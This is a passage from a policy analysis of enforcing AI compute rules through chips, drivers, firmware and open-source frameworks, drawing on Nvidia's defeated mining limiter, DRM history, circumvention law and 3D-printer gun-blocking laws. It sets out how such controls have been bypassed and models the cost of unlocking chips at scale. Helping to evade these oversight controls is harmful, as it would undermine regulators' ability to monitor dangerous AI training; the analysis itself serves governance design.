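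In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

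Foster has an interest in the outcome and said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm it. But his account fits what Nvidia has said and done in public. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged that it could develop a system that transmits limited telemetry, including a chip's location. Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require a tool for verifying location.

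Nvidia can therefore very likely check the location of recent chips if their owners cooperate. The industry's doubts are more justified for smugglers, because Nvidia has published no evidence that Fleet Intelligence can find a chip whose owner wants to hide it. The March text allows for this difference, since it requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring owners to have a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If the chip itself had to check that licence, a read-only agent would not be enough, and Nvidia would have to build something much closer to Petrie's usage licence.

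## What happened when Nvidia restricted its cards through drivers?

Fleet Intelligence can't slow a chip down, but Nvidia has released other software that can. In February 2021, it launched a gaming card that ran at full speed for games but at about half speed when its owner used it to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The restriction changed what miners would pay for Nvidia's cards. It also failed repeatedly, first because Nvidia made a mistake and then because a mining company found ways to lift it.

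### Why Nvidia slowed down mining

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid miners to add transactions to its public ledger. Miners used computers to search for a code that the network would accept, and the first to find one earned some Ethereum. Finding a code took an enormous number of guesses, which graphics cards can make quickly. A card's guessing speed is called its hash rate and is measured in millions of guesses a second (MH/s). Miners commonly joined pools that split earnings by hash rate, so a card with half the hash rate earned about half as much.

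Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, gives a simple formula for the price of a card, C, when miners are the buyers who set it:

C = a × H × E × T

H is the card's hash rate, E is the price of Ethereum, T is how long the miner expects to use the card, and a is the amount of Ethereum earned per unit of hash rate. The formula leaves out electricity and the card's resale value. It shows how Nvidia's limit was supposed to work, though Wilson wasn't writing about the limit. Halving H halves what a miner would pay for the card but makes no difference to gamers, who should then be able to outbid miners.

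Cryptocurrency miners and speculators bought a quarter of the graphics cards shipped in the first three months of 2021, for about $500 million, according to an estimate by Jon Peddie Research cited in Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021*. The consultancy inferred this by comparing the number of cards sold per PC with the usual trend.

During an earlier mining boom in 2017, Nvidia's senior managers hoped to sell to miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, fined Nvidia $5.5 million for not telling investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming revenue. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the order, the company couldn't track which gaming cards people had bought for mining.

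In 2021, Nvidia tried to use software to separate gamers from miners. On 18 February, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for the RTX 3060, a card due out a week later, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia would sell miners a separate range of cards without display outputs, called CMPs (cryptocurrency mining processors).

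### The driver that left out the limit

Owners can replace a driver, so a limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove. Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver* reports that Nvidia also said going back to an older driver wouldn't restore the card's mining speed.

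Rumours soon spread that miners in China had beaten the limit. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reports that none of the Chinese miners and pool operators interviewed had seen a real way around it.

Then Nvidia lifted the limit by mistake. In the second week of March 2021, it gave developers and members of a Windows testing programme a beta driver that still contained internal development code. On most RTX 3060s, this driver let owners mine at full speed. Nvidia admitted the error and withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

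*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains why the release was hard to undo. The limit relied on signature checks to keep out altered drivers and firmware, but Nvidia had signed the beta driver itself, so the cards accepted it. The driver also had no expiry date, and people who only wanted to mine had little reason to install a newer one. The handshake may have worked as designed, because a signature only proves who released a program and can't show whether the program enforces a rule.

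The first version of the limit had lasted less than three weeks, though the driver did less damage than it could have. It was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

### Three versions in a year

Nvidia couldn't fix the limit on cards whose owners kept the faulty driver, so it changed the cards it hadn't yet shipped. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* quotes Nvidia's notice that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 would require a driver with an updated limiter. TechPowerUp reported a test in which one of the revised cards mined at about 21 MH/s from the start. An RTX 3060 without the limit can reach about 47 MH/s, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*.

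Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia would extend the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would start shipping in late May. Their boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, its most expensive card of that generation.

The mining software company NiceHash did the most to defeat the later versions. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) dates the company's first partial unlock to August 2021 and its full unlock of most cards to May 2022. By then, Nvidia had put a third version on two new models. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash largely defeated that version later the same month.

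| Version | On sale from | Who lifted the limit, and when |
|---|---|---|
| First: original RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | Nvidia, by mistake, in March 2021 |
| Second: revised RTX 3060, and new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards | May 2021 | NiceHash, to 70% of full speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 |
| Third: RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB | Early 2022 | NiceHash, to 90% of full speed in May 2022 |

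The second version therefore worked fully for about three months and partly for almost a year. The third lost most of its effect in less than five months, so Nvidia's experience with the earlier versions doesn't seem to have made the third last much longer.

Nvidia's own security was also a concern. On 1 March 2022, a hacker group that claimed to have stolen a terabyte of the company's data said it was selling software to bypass the limit, according to Cryptonewz's *Nvidia Hackers Are Selling Software to Bypass Ethereum Hashrate Limiter* (2022). The group's claim is poor evidence that the software worked, because the group was trying to sell it.

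Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without its mining limit and didn't mention the change in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal with a test on Ethereum Classic, a similar cryptocurrency. The new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 75 to more than 103 MH/s.

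Nvidia's reason for removing the limit is unclear. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) suggests that the company wanted to clear unsold stock by making the cards attractive to miners. PC Gamer found this unconvincing, because mining was nowhere near profitable at the energy prices of the time, even at the higher hash rate. Nvidia more likely dropped the limit because it no longer had a purpose.

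### Did the limit work while it lasted?

NiceHash said the limit "did not discourage miners at all", according to Digital Money Box's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'*. But NiceHash had an interest in saying so, and its claim is inconsistent with card prices.

The best evidence comes from TechSpot (2021), which tracked eBay prices each month. In August 2021, most RTX 3060 Ti cards with the mining limit sold for around $850, while those without it sold for at least $1,250. RTX 3080 cards sold for $1,400 to $1,500 with the limit and more than $1,800 without. TechSpot had tested both kinds of RTX 3080 and found no difference in games, so buyers almost certainly paid the extra for mining, and gamers who chose limited cards saved hundreds of dollars.

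It is harder to tell whether gamers were outbidding miners for the limited cards. NiceHash had already raised the limit to 70%, so an unlimited card could mine 1.43 times as fast as a limited one. If miners were setting the price of both, Wilson's formula implies that the unlimited card should also cost about 1.43 times as much. If gamers had bid the limited card above what miners would pay, the gap should be smaller. The unlimited RTX 3080 cost roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the limited one, which suggests that gamers were outbidding miners. For the RTX 3060 Ti, the ratio was about 1.47, so miners may still have been competing for the limited version at a price that reflected its lower earnings. These figures are too rough to settle the question, but they show how a limit can make a card cheaper without driving miners away.

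The limit didn't end the shortage either. An RTX 3060 Ti with the limit still cost more than twice its $400 list price. In *Galax's GeForce RTX 3060 LHR Hits the Market for Nearly $1,000*, Shilov found an RTX 3060 with the limit on sale in South Korea for $966, almost three times the US list price. Miners had little use for that card, so other buyers must have faced a shortage too.

Price changes over time are weaker evidence of the limit's effect. Between July and August 2021, Ethereum's price rose by about 60%, while the average resale price of Nvidia's cards rose by only 2%. The limit may not explain this, because AMD's cards had no such restriction and their prices were also fairly steady. Changes for individual models ranged from a 1% fall to an 11% rise for AMD, and from a 6% fall to a 14% rise for Nvidia.

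Nvidia's separate mining cards sold well only briefly. In its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*, Nvidia reported sales of $155 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2022 and forecast $400 million for the second. Sales were $266 million in the second quarter and $105 million in the third, according to Club386's *Nvidia reports record revenue of $7.10bn but CMP sales divebombed*. They dropped to $24 million in the fourth quarter, which ended in January 2022. The year's total of $550 million was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

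Nvidia's dedicated mining cards (CMPs) weren't especially good at mining. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared Nvidia's figures for them with a mining website's figures for gaming cards. The smallest CMP produced 26 MH/s at 125 watts, only slightly better than the revised RTX 3060 with its limit on, which produced 21 MH/s at 119 watts. An RTX 3060 Ti without a limit produced 60 MH/s at 120 watts. The mining cards also had no display outputs, so miners couldn't sell them to gamers afterwards. This was a serious drawback because Ethereum had already announced plans to end mining.

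Sales fell most sharply after NiceHash's partial success in August 2021, but the approaching end of mining could also explain the drop. Nvidia couldn't say how much difference the limit had made. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* states that nearly all its desktop gaming cards of that generation now shipped with the limit, and that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. The limiter slowed cards but sent Nvidia no reports, so the company had to guess who was buying them, as it had in 2017.

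### Other restrictions on the same cards

Nvidia has also used drivers and their licences to stop businesses from buying GeForce cards, its gaming range, in place of its more expensive professional ones. In late 2017, it added a term to the GeForce driver licence that barred use in data centres, with an exception for blockchain processing, which includes mining. Nvidia stood to gain, since its data-centre cards cost several times as much. The ban was only contractual, and the driver still worked in data centres.

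A contract can be enough to restrain a large cloud company, which has lawyers and needs Nvidia's goodwill to get more chips. It seems to have had less effect on smaller firms. Rahman and Tajdari list the RTX 5090, a recent GeForce card, among the cloud hardware they used for their 2026 experiments, so customers can still rent gaming cards for AI work. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the licence, because the cards may not have been in a data centre or their owner may have had permission.

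Another restriction was technical: for years, the GeForce driver for Windows stopped working if it detected that it was running in a virtual machine. This encouraged businesses that wanted several users to share a server to buy Nvidia's professional cards, which the company supported for that purpose. Hobbyists found ways around the check long before Nvidia removed it in the spring of 2021.

The GeForce driver also caps the number of videos a card can encode, or compress, at the same time. The cap protects sales of professional cards to companies that process a lot of video, such as streaming services. Unofficial software that removes the cap has circulated for years, and Nvidia has raised it from two videos to five in 2023 and eight in 2024.

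These technical restrictions were weak against hobbyists, but they could still serve Nvidia's purpose because a business that depends on its servers has good reason to avoid unofficial changes that the next update could break. The same caution could lead ordinary companies to comply with a safety rule enforced this way, though it would do little to stop a determined evader.

### Would an AI rule do better?

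Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect. Every miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network would reject the results of any other, so Nvidia's engineers could study it in advance and design a check that did not affect games. AI training has no single algorithm. Developers often change their methods, and inference and scientific programs use many of the same matrix multiplications. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can still recognise training, but only if its readings are genuine. The difference between mining and training is an argument against any AI rule that slows a chip according to what it is doing.

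A limit on all work avoids this problem, which is why Petrie considered a usage licence simpler than the mining limiter. Such a limit could also remain effective for longer as technology changes. O'Gara and colleagues note that metering several quantities at once would give regulators some flexibility if the key inputs to AI development changed. Nvidia's limit was tied to Ethereum and a few similar currencies. By August 2021, according to TechSpot, miners had sometimes found other currencies more profitable on certain cards.

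A usage licence would still be vulnerable to the kind of mistake Nvidia made in March 2021. If a manufacturer signed a single firmware release that left out the licence check, owners could install it and refuse all later updates. Rollback protection wouldn't stop them, because they would never need to go back to an older version.

Attestation offers a remedy that Nvidia didn't have for its gaming cards. The manufacturer could withdraw its reference values for the faulty release, and any chip still running it would fail its daily or weekly check, so the regulator would know which owners to question. This works only if the limit is in the firmware rather than the driver.

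The buyers also differ. Miners and gamers bought the same cards from the same shops, and Nvidia rarely knew which was which. The chips for a large AI training run are in data centres, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A regulator can name these companies, inspect their buildings and fine them. This makes AI rules much easier to enforce than Nvidia's limits on mining were, unless the operator is a smuggler's shell company.

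Defeating the mining limit paid off immediately. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit could make about $5 a day in profit. Lifting the limit roughly doubled the card's mining income, so it was worth at least $2.50 a day if electricity costs stayed the same, or more than $900,000 a year for someone with 1,000 cards. NiceHash could also spread the cost of defeating the limit over all the miners who used its software.

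The rewards for evading an AI rule depend on the rule's design. A company that hides a training run from a regulator may wait months for a finished model and longer for any income from it, and it could be discovered at any point. Evasion should therefore be less tempting than it was for miners. A usage licence creates a stronger motive than miners had, because a chip without a licence earns nothing, while a limited gaming card could still mine at half speed. A state that wants a military advantage may not care about the cost.

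Such a state would also have every reason to hide its success. NiceHash advertised each success because it wanted customers, so Nvidia soon learned that it needed a better limiter. If a government laboratory secretly defeated a usage licence, the manufacturer might go on relying on a broken control for years.

An AI rule would probably have to last longer than the mining limit did. The limit's second version held for almost a year before it was fully defeated, and Nvidia didn't need to keep improving it because Ethereum ended mining about four months later. If a firmware limit for AI failed as quickly, purpose-built hardware would still be at least six months away, even if work on it began the day the limit came out and took only as long as CNAS's shortest estimate.

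The limit was a commercial choice, and Nvidia made exceptions when they suited it. It left the RTX 3090 unrestricted and removed the limit from the other cards without announcing it. A law could require a manufacturer to maintain a control and report any failure, which would give AI rules an advantage over a voluntary scheme. But Nvidia also avoided the step that would anger customers most. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that it promised not to slow down cards people already owned. Adding a usage limit to AI chips already in data centres would require Nvidia to restrict hardware it has already sold, to customers who spend far more than gamers do.

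## What does the history of copy protection show?

Film studios, record companies and games firms restricted what customers could do with their own equipment long before Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining. They used digital rights management (DRM), technology that controls how people can use a file or device after paying for it. For example, DRM can block a rented film after 48 hours or stop a console from playing copied games.

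Ordinary encryption keeps a message from outsiders, and the sender trusts the recipient with the key. With digital rights management (DRM), the sender distrusts the recipient. A DVD player must unscramble a film to show it, so the customer has both the scrambled film and its key. The seller can only hide the key and hope nobody finds it. A manufacturer that restricts what its AI chips can do has much the same problem, because the owner has the chip, its firmware and plenty of time to study them.

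### The Darknet argument

The best-known case against DRM came from four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share files without permission, from swapping discs with friends to using file-sharing networks. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, either because an expert defeats the protection or because the work leaks before anyone applies it.
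2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

If all three are true, one unprotected copy is enough, because one expert can remove the protection and everyone else can download the result. Better protection might delay that first copy, but it doesn't stop people from copying it. Biddle and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated DRM is ineffective if copies spread instantly. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, even weak DRM would work very well, since each group would need its own expert.

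They also ask whether a system is vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere", meaning that whatever someone learns by defeating one device unlocks all the others of that type. In a strong system, the next device takes as much work to defeat as the first. They judge most commercial DRM to be weak in this sense.

The argument covers works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. Biddle and colleagues explicitly leave out military and industrial secrets, which few people receive. Large clusters of AI chips also have few owners, and suppliers usually know who those owners are.

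### How long protection lasted

Later products give a fair test of these assumptions.

| Product | Launch | First public defeat | What helped the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 1996 | 1999 | Lawsuits against companies that sold copying software |
| Blu-ray | 2006 | Early 2007 | Replaceable keys and updates to players |
| Streaming video | 2007, for Netflix | Popular new series usually leak within a day | Online accounts, frequent updates and convenience |
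| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Updates, bans from online play and a lawsuit |
| Xbox One | 2013 | None in its first ten years | Hardware designed to resist its owner, and online accounts |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Revised hardware, online bans and prosecutions |
| iPhone | 2007 | Within weeks | Signed updates and new hardware |

The first assumption has held up very well for films. DVD protection lasted about three years, but Biddle and colleagues point out that it fell soon after sharing video became practical, so its earlier survival may be little evidence that it was strong. The companies behind Blu-ray planned for failure by making it possible to revoke a compromised player's keys and use new ones on later discs. This reduced the damage to future releases but couldn't recall films people had already copied. Programmes still leak from streaming services, although these services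 have more control because they can change their protection at any time and close a customer's account.

Faster internet connections have borne out the third assumption. The second needs qualification, because many people pay for works they could copy. DVDs were a huge commercial success even though their copy protection was broken, and hundreds of millions of people now subscribe to streaming services. A subscription costs little and saves them the trouble of finding a safe copy. DRM that fails as a technical barrier can therefore still be useful to the seller if getting around it is more trouble than most customers will accept.

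Copy protection has often worked better for consoles and phones than for films because it is built into the device. A copied game is useless to someone whose console won't run it. If one expert finds a way around the protection, millions of people can still benefit, but each of them has to modify their own console, risking a ban from online play, and may have to do it again after an update.

Attackers' motives also matter. For more than three years, Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, which satisfied many hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs. Sony removed the feature in April 2010, after a first partial attack, and much more serious breaches followed within a year. Microsoft later gave Xbox One owners an approved way to run their own software. Two consoles are too few to prove that such access deterred attacks, but a control that doesn't get in legitimate users' way probably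 attracts fewer skilled attackers.

Updates can't repair every fault. The one in the Switch was in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, so Nintendo could fix it only in newly made consoles. Apple had a similar problem with several generations of iPhone. Otherwise, its updates have made the phone steadily harder to unlock, and owners generally can't go back to older software once Apple stops approving it. In 2019, a company that trades in security flaws publicly offered up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. The high price suggests that the protection was good, but also that somebody expected to buy a way past it, and such buyers have no reason to announce their success.

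### Laws against circumvention

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits people from bypassing technology, such as DRM, that controls access to a copyrighted work, and from making or selling tools designed for that purpose. The ban on tools probably matters more, because most people can't defeat DRM without someone else's help. Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules for profit can face up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

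Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing copy protection. Since 2010, for example, an exemption has allowed phone owners to "jailbreak" their phones, which means removing the limits on which software they run. The exemptions don't permit anyone to sell tools for bypassing the protection.

The law has worked best against businesses and people whom the authorities could find. The American company 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, closed in 2004 after losing in court. In 2022, a US court sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for helping to run a business that sold devices for playing pirated games on Nintendo consoles.

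The ban on circumvention tools had much less effect on free tools from anonymous authors than on commercial ones. Biddle and colleagues describe how code for defeating DVD protection spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although developing it was in principle a crime. A ban on tools for evading AI chip limits would probably have similar results. It could stop a neocloud from buying such a tool openly, but a foreign government could develop its own.

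Section 1201 might not cover those tools, because it protects access to copyrighted works and a usage licence restricts computation. A manufacturer could argue that its firmware is copyrighted, but in 2004 an appeals court rejected a similar argument from the printer company Lexmark, which wanted to keep a rival's chips out of its toner cartridges. Courts have since disagreed about how closely a Section 1201 claim must be tied to copyright. A legislature that wanted to protect chip limits would do better to ban such tools in a separate law.

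### When protection harms the user

In 2005, customers discovered that Sony BMG had put one of two copy-protection programs on about 22 million music CDs. Inserting one of these discs into a Windows computer installed software that altered the operating system to interfere with copying. One program reported what people listened to, even if they had refused the licence terms, and the terms didn't mention the other program.

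Security researcher Mark Russinovich revealed in October 2005 that one of the programs behaved like a rootkit, software that intruders use to hide their activity on a computer. Both programs were hard to remove and created security flaws that unrelated malicious software later exploited. Sony's first removal tool made computers even less secure. After lawsuits and criminal investigations, the company recalled discs and stopped using the system.

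Section 1201 helped keep the problem secret. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, had already found some of the flaws, but he waited several weeks to publish while he asked lawyers whether he might be breaking the law.

The affair is a warning about putting safety rules in drivers or firmware. Such software has extensive control over the machine, and if a government makes it compulsory, a single mistake could expose every data centre that complies. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent is open-source and read-only, but software that enforces a usage limit would have to be more intrusive. A law against circumvention would need to clearly exempt the independent experts whom Petrie wanted to test the licensing firmware.

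### Banknotes: a public rule in private software

The Counterfeit Deterrence System recognises patterns on banknotes and blocks attempts to open, edit or print them, according to GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology. Central banks developed the system, and Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003, so people who open a scan of a banknote in the program may be unable to edit it. Office photocopiers had already contained similar checks for years, as the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo (2011) points out.

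The anti-counterfeiting check is probably the closest precedent for a safety rule in a dominant framework, because it serves the public, a few suppliers include it, and most of their customers never notice it. The central banks say companies adopt it voluntarily. They keep the technical details secret, and there is no reliable public estimate of how many computers have the check or how much counterfeiting it prevents.

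GIMP, the best-known free image editor, doesn't include the system. The central banks supply the detector as compiled code and keep its source code secret, while GIMP's licence requires its developers to share theirs. Anyone blocked by Photoshop can install GIMP in a few minutes. Biddle and colleagues foresaw this weakness. They called software detectors "largely meaningless" on ordinary computers because users can switch to other software.

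They also expected companies to avoid detectors unless a law required them, since a detector makes a product less useful. Banknote detectors have been an exception for more than 20 years, probably because few honest customers need to edit images of banknotes. A check that is easy to avoid can still deter someone tempted to print a few notes at home. A serious forger can get past the software but still needs convincing paper and ink, and risks prison.

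Central banks have another advantage over AI regulators because they design the banknotes. They can add patterns that a machine will recognise and give software companies the details before the notes go into circulation. Dangerous training runs carry no such identifying mark. Fabbaloo predicted in 2011 that similar checks would fail on 3D printers, because there are far more forbidden objects than forbidden documents.

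### A live test on 3D printers

Two American states have passed laws that could require such checks. The laws are meant to stop 3D printers from making guns or certain gun parts, which printer owners can otherwise produce at home without a serial number. New York's rule is in a budget bill signed on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). California's governor signed AB 2047 on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

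As of early December 2026, neither law prevented anyone from selling an ordinary printer. In New York, a panel of experts must first recommend standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that the requirement won't start before 2029, and will start later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready. Once it starts, a company could face a $5,000 penalty for each printer it sells illegally, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*.

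California's law became much weaker on its way through the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version, which from December 2029 would have banned sales of printers without the technology, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), contains neither a fixed date nor the new crime. It depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation, in the following way:

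1. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology.
2. If ASTM has, and the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements.
3. One year after that, selling a printer that doesn't meet them becomes illegal.
4. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

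A standard published just before that deadline could therefore lead to a ban as late as mid-2032. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that there will never be a standard, because many gun parts have the same shapes as harmless objects. If the software allowed a model of a hand drill, for instance, gun designers could make their weapons look like drills.

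That prediction is too confident. A standard could accept some errors, and the June bill had explicitly ruled out requiring perfect detection. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes software for comparing shapes, told ABC News that the technology is "mature" and ready for this use. But Physna could profit from the laws, and recognising a known part is easier than recognising one altered to avoid detection. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said the plan is "not going to work", even though the association supports both states' legislation.

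A program called a slicer turns a design into instructions for a 3D printer, much as a compiler does for a chip. GNET suggested adding gun detection to commercial slicers, but popular slicers such as Cura and PrusaSlicer are open source, so users could remove the check from them. The June bill offered manufacturers two main solutions, both of which require the printer itself to enforce the rule. They could put the check in the printer's firmware or make the printer accept instructions only from an approved slicer.

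Requiring 3D printers to block guns also harms people who never print one. The digital-rights group EFF compares New York's plan to DRM and warns that established manufacturers could use it to tie customers to their own products and keep out competitors. It also expects false positives to block lawful designs. A rule that made AI chips accept only approved frameworks could similarly strengthen Nvidia's position and burden researchers who write their own frameworks.

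California and New York have at least made their requirements depend on evidence that the technology works. An AI law could do the same, though California's example shows that this can delay a rule indefinitely. Both laws apply to sales, so people can keep the printers they already own. Decker estimates that there are more than three million worldwide. AI chips already in use pose the same problem.

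### What it costs to unlock each chip

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, argues that proposals for controlling AI chips are very similar to DRM in their design and enforcement. In both cases, a supplier signs a licence, and a device in the hands of a possible opponent checks it before doing what its owner wants. Rohlf was responding to the CNAS report on governable chips and a similar RAND report.

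CNAS cited the iPhone's security processor as an encouraging example. Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up, but expects a state to spend far more on evading export controls than anyone spends on jailbreaking phones. He therefore thinks a control must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. Flaws would be hard to fix later, because the opponent has the chips and may refuse the update. The control would also be useless if the opponent could buy equally powerful chips without it.

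These are strong objections to relying on firmware against a state, but weaker ones to relying on it against smugglers and companies with less money. Chips without controls would also matter less as newer chips with controls outnumbered them, but Chinese manufacturers would have no obvious reason to build the controls in.

The comparison with DRM is also less discouraging than it first appears, because one unlocked chip is almost useless for training a large model, whereas one leaked film can be copied for everyone. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed 10,000 chips for 18 days, and bigger projects need more chips for months. The cost of unlocking thousands of chips and keeping them running therefore matters more than whether someone can unlock one in a laboratory. Rohlf similarly writes that the cost of an attack should at best grow in line with the number of chips.

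The cost per chip of getting past the control is F/n + c, where F is the one-off cost of finding a method, n is the number of chips, and c is the cost of applying the method to each one. Suppose F is $20 million. If all the chips share a flaw that software can exploit, c might be $50. If each chip has its own secret that a technician must extract with special equipment, c might be $10,000. These figures are invented, but they show how much the cost per chip can depend on c.

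| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip with a shared flaw | Cost per chip if each needs separate work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,050 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,050 | $12,000 |
| 100,000 | $250 | $10,200 |

If the chips share a flaw, the attack costs less per chip as the cluster grows, just as more downloads spread the cost of copying a film. If each chip needs separate work, the cost never falls below $10,000 per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each would then add 40% to the price of the cluster, compared with 7% for the shared flaw.

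Physical work also takes time and can destroy chips. If a technician could unlock one chip a day, a team of 100 would need 100 working days for the whole cluster. If one attempt in five ruined the chip, the owner would have to start with 12,500 chips, and the extra 2,500 would cost another $75 million. Afterward, the owner could not install updates that might restore the limit, and would probably have no help from the manufacturer when something broke. A determined state could manage all this, but a smuggler might well decide to sell the chips to someone else.

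A regulator could therefore ask for evidence of c as well as a general assurance that a control is secure. Petrie's firmware licence could have a very low c if someone found a flaw in the code, and c would be close to zero if the regulator's signing key leaked. Petrie's later design puts thousands of security blocks in each chip to try to raise c. The number of blocks would make little difference if an attack could defeat them through software alone.

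The Darknet argument applies again once training is finished, because the result is a file. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and a single server with eight H100s could run it easily. If one group evaded the limit long enough to train a dangerous model and then released it, everyone else could use it without unlocking 10,000 chips. Making each chip expensive to unlock is therefore a much better defence against secret training than against the use of a model that has already leaked. The proposal for CUDA to refuse uncertified models has this weakness, since a user would need only a few chips that didn't make the check.

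## Can a rule survive in open-source code?

PyTorch's licence lets anyone change the code, so its maintainers couldn't sue someone for removing a safety rule, whereas film studios can sue a company that sells tools for removing copy protection. Whether a rule in open-source code survives therefore depends on how many operators would bother to remove it and how hard it would be for them to maintain their own version afterwards.

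### What the licences permit

PyTorch's licence does not limit what anyone may use the software for. A copy in Android's code repository permits "redistribution and use in source and binary forms, with or without modification". A reply in *Question about PyTorch license or SPDX tag*, a developer forum thread, identifies it as the three-clause BSD licence, one of the most common in open source. Two of the clauses require anyone who redistributes the software to keep the copyright notice, and the third stops them from using the contributors' names to promote their own version.

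JAX and XLA use the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires people who distribute changed files to mark them as changed. Triton's MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notice. Under either licence, an operator can delete a rule from its own copy without having to tell anyone.

The maintainers could release new versions on stricter terms, but they can't withdraw the permission already given for old ones. In March 2024, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, adopted a licence that restricted cloud companies. About a week later, the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork of the last open version, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several of the companies that pay for PyTorch could easily back a fork of it too.

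These licences don't override other laws. If a government required developers to log large training runs, a company that deleted the log would break the law even if it had respected PyTorch's copyright. The obligation would come from the government, and the code in PyTorch would only be a convenient way to comply.

### Why stricter licences don't close the gap

Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) that covers Linux, require anyone who distributes a modified version of the software to share its source code on the same terms. Courts enforce these licences. In 2004, for example, a Munich court ordered the network equipment company Sitecom to stop distributing GPL software unless it met the licence's conditions.

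Copyleft licences let people change code but require them to share their changes if they distribute it. If PyTorch used the GPL, a lab could therefore remove a rule and train a model in its own data centre without sharing the altered code. A variant called the AGPL also covers modified software that people use over a network. That might apply to the program behind a chatbot, but not to a private training run.

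Version 3 of the GPL would make a rule harder to defend, because anyone who distributes software under it gives up the right to use anti-circumvention laws, such as Section 1201, against people exercising their rights under the licence.

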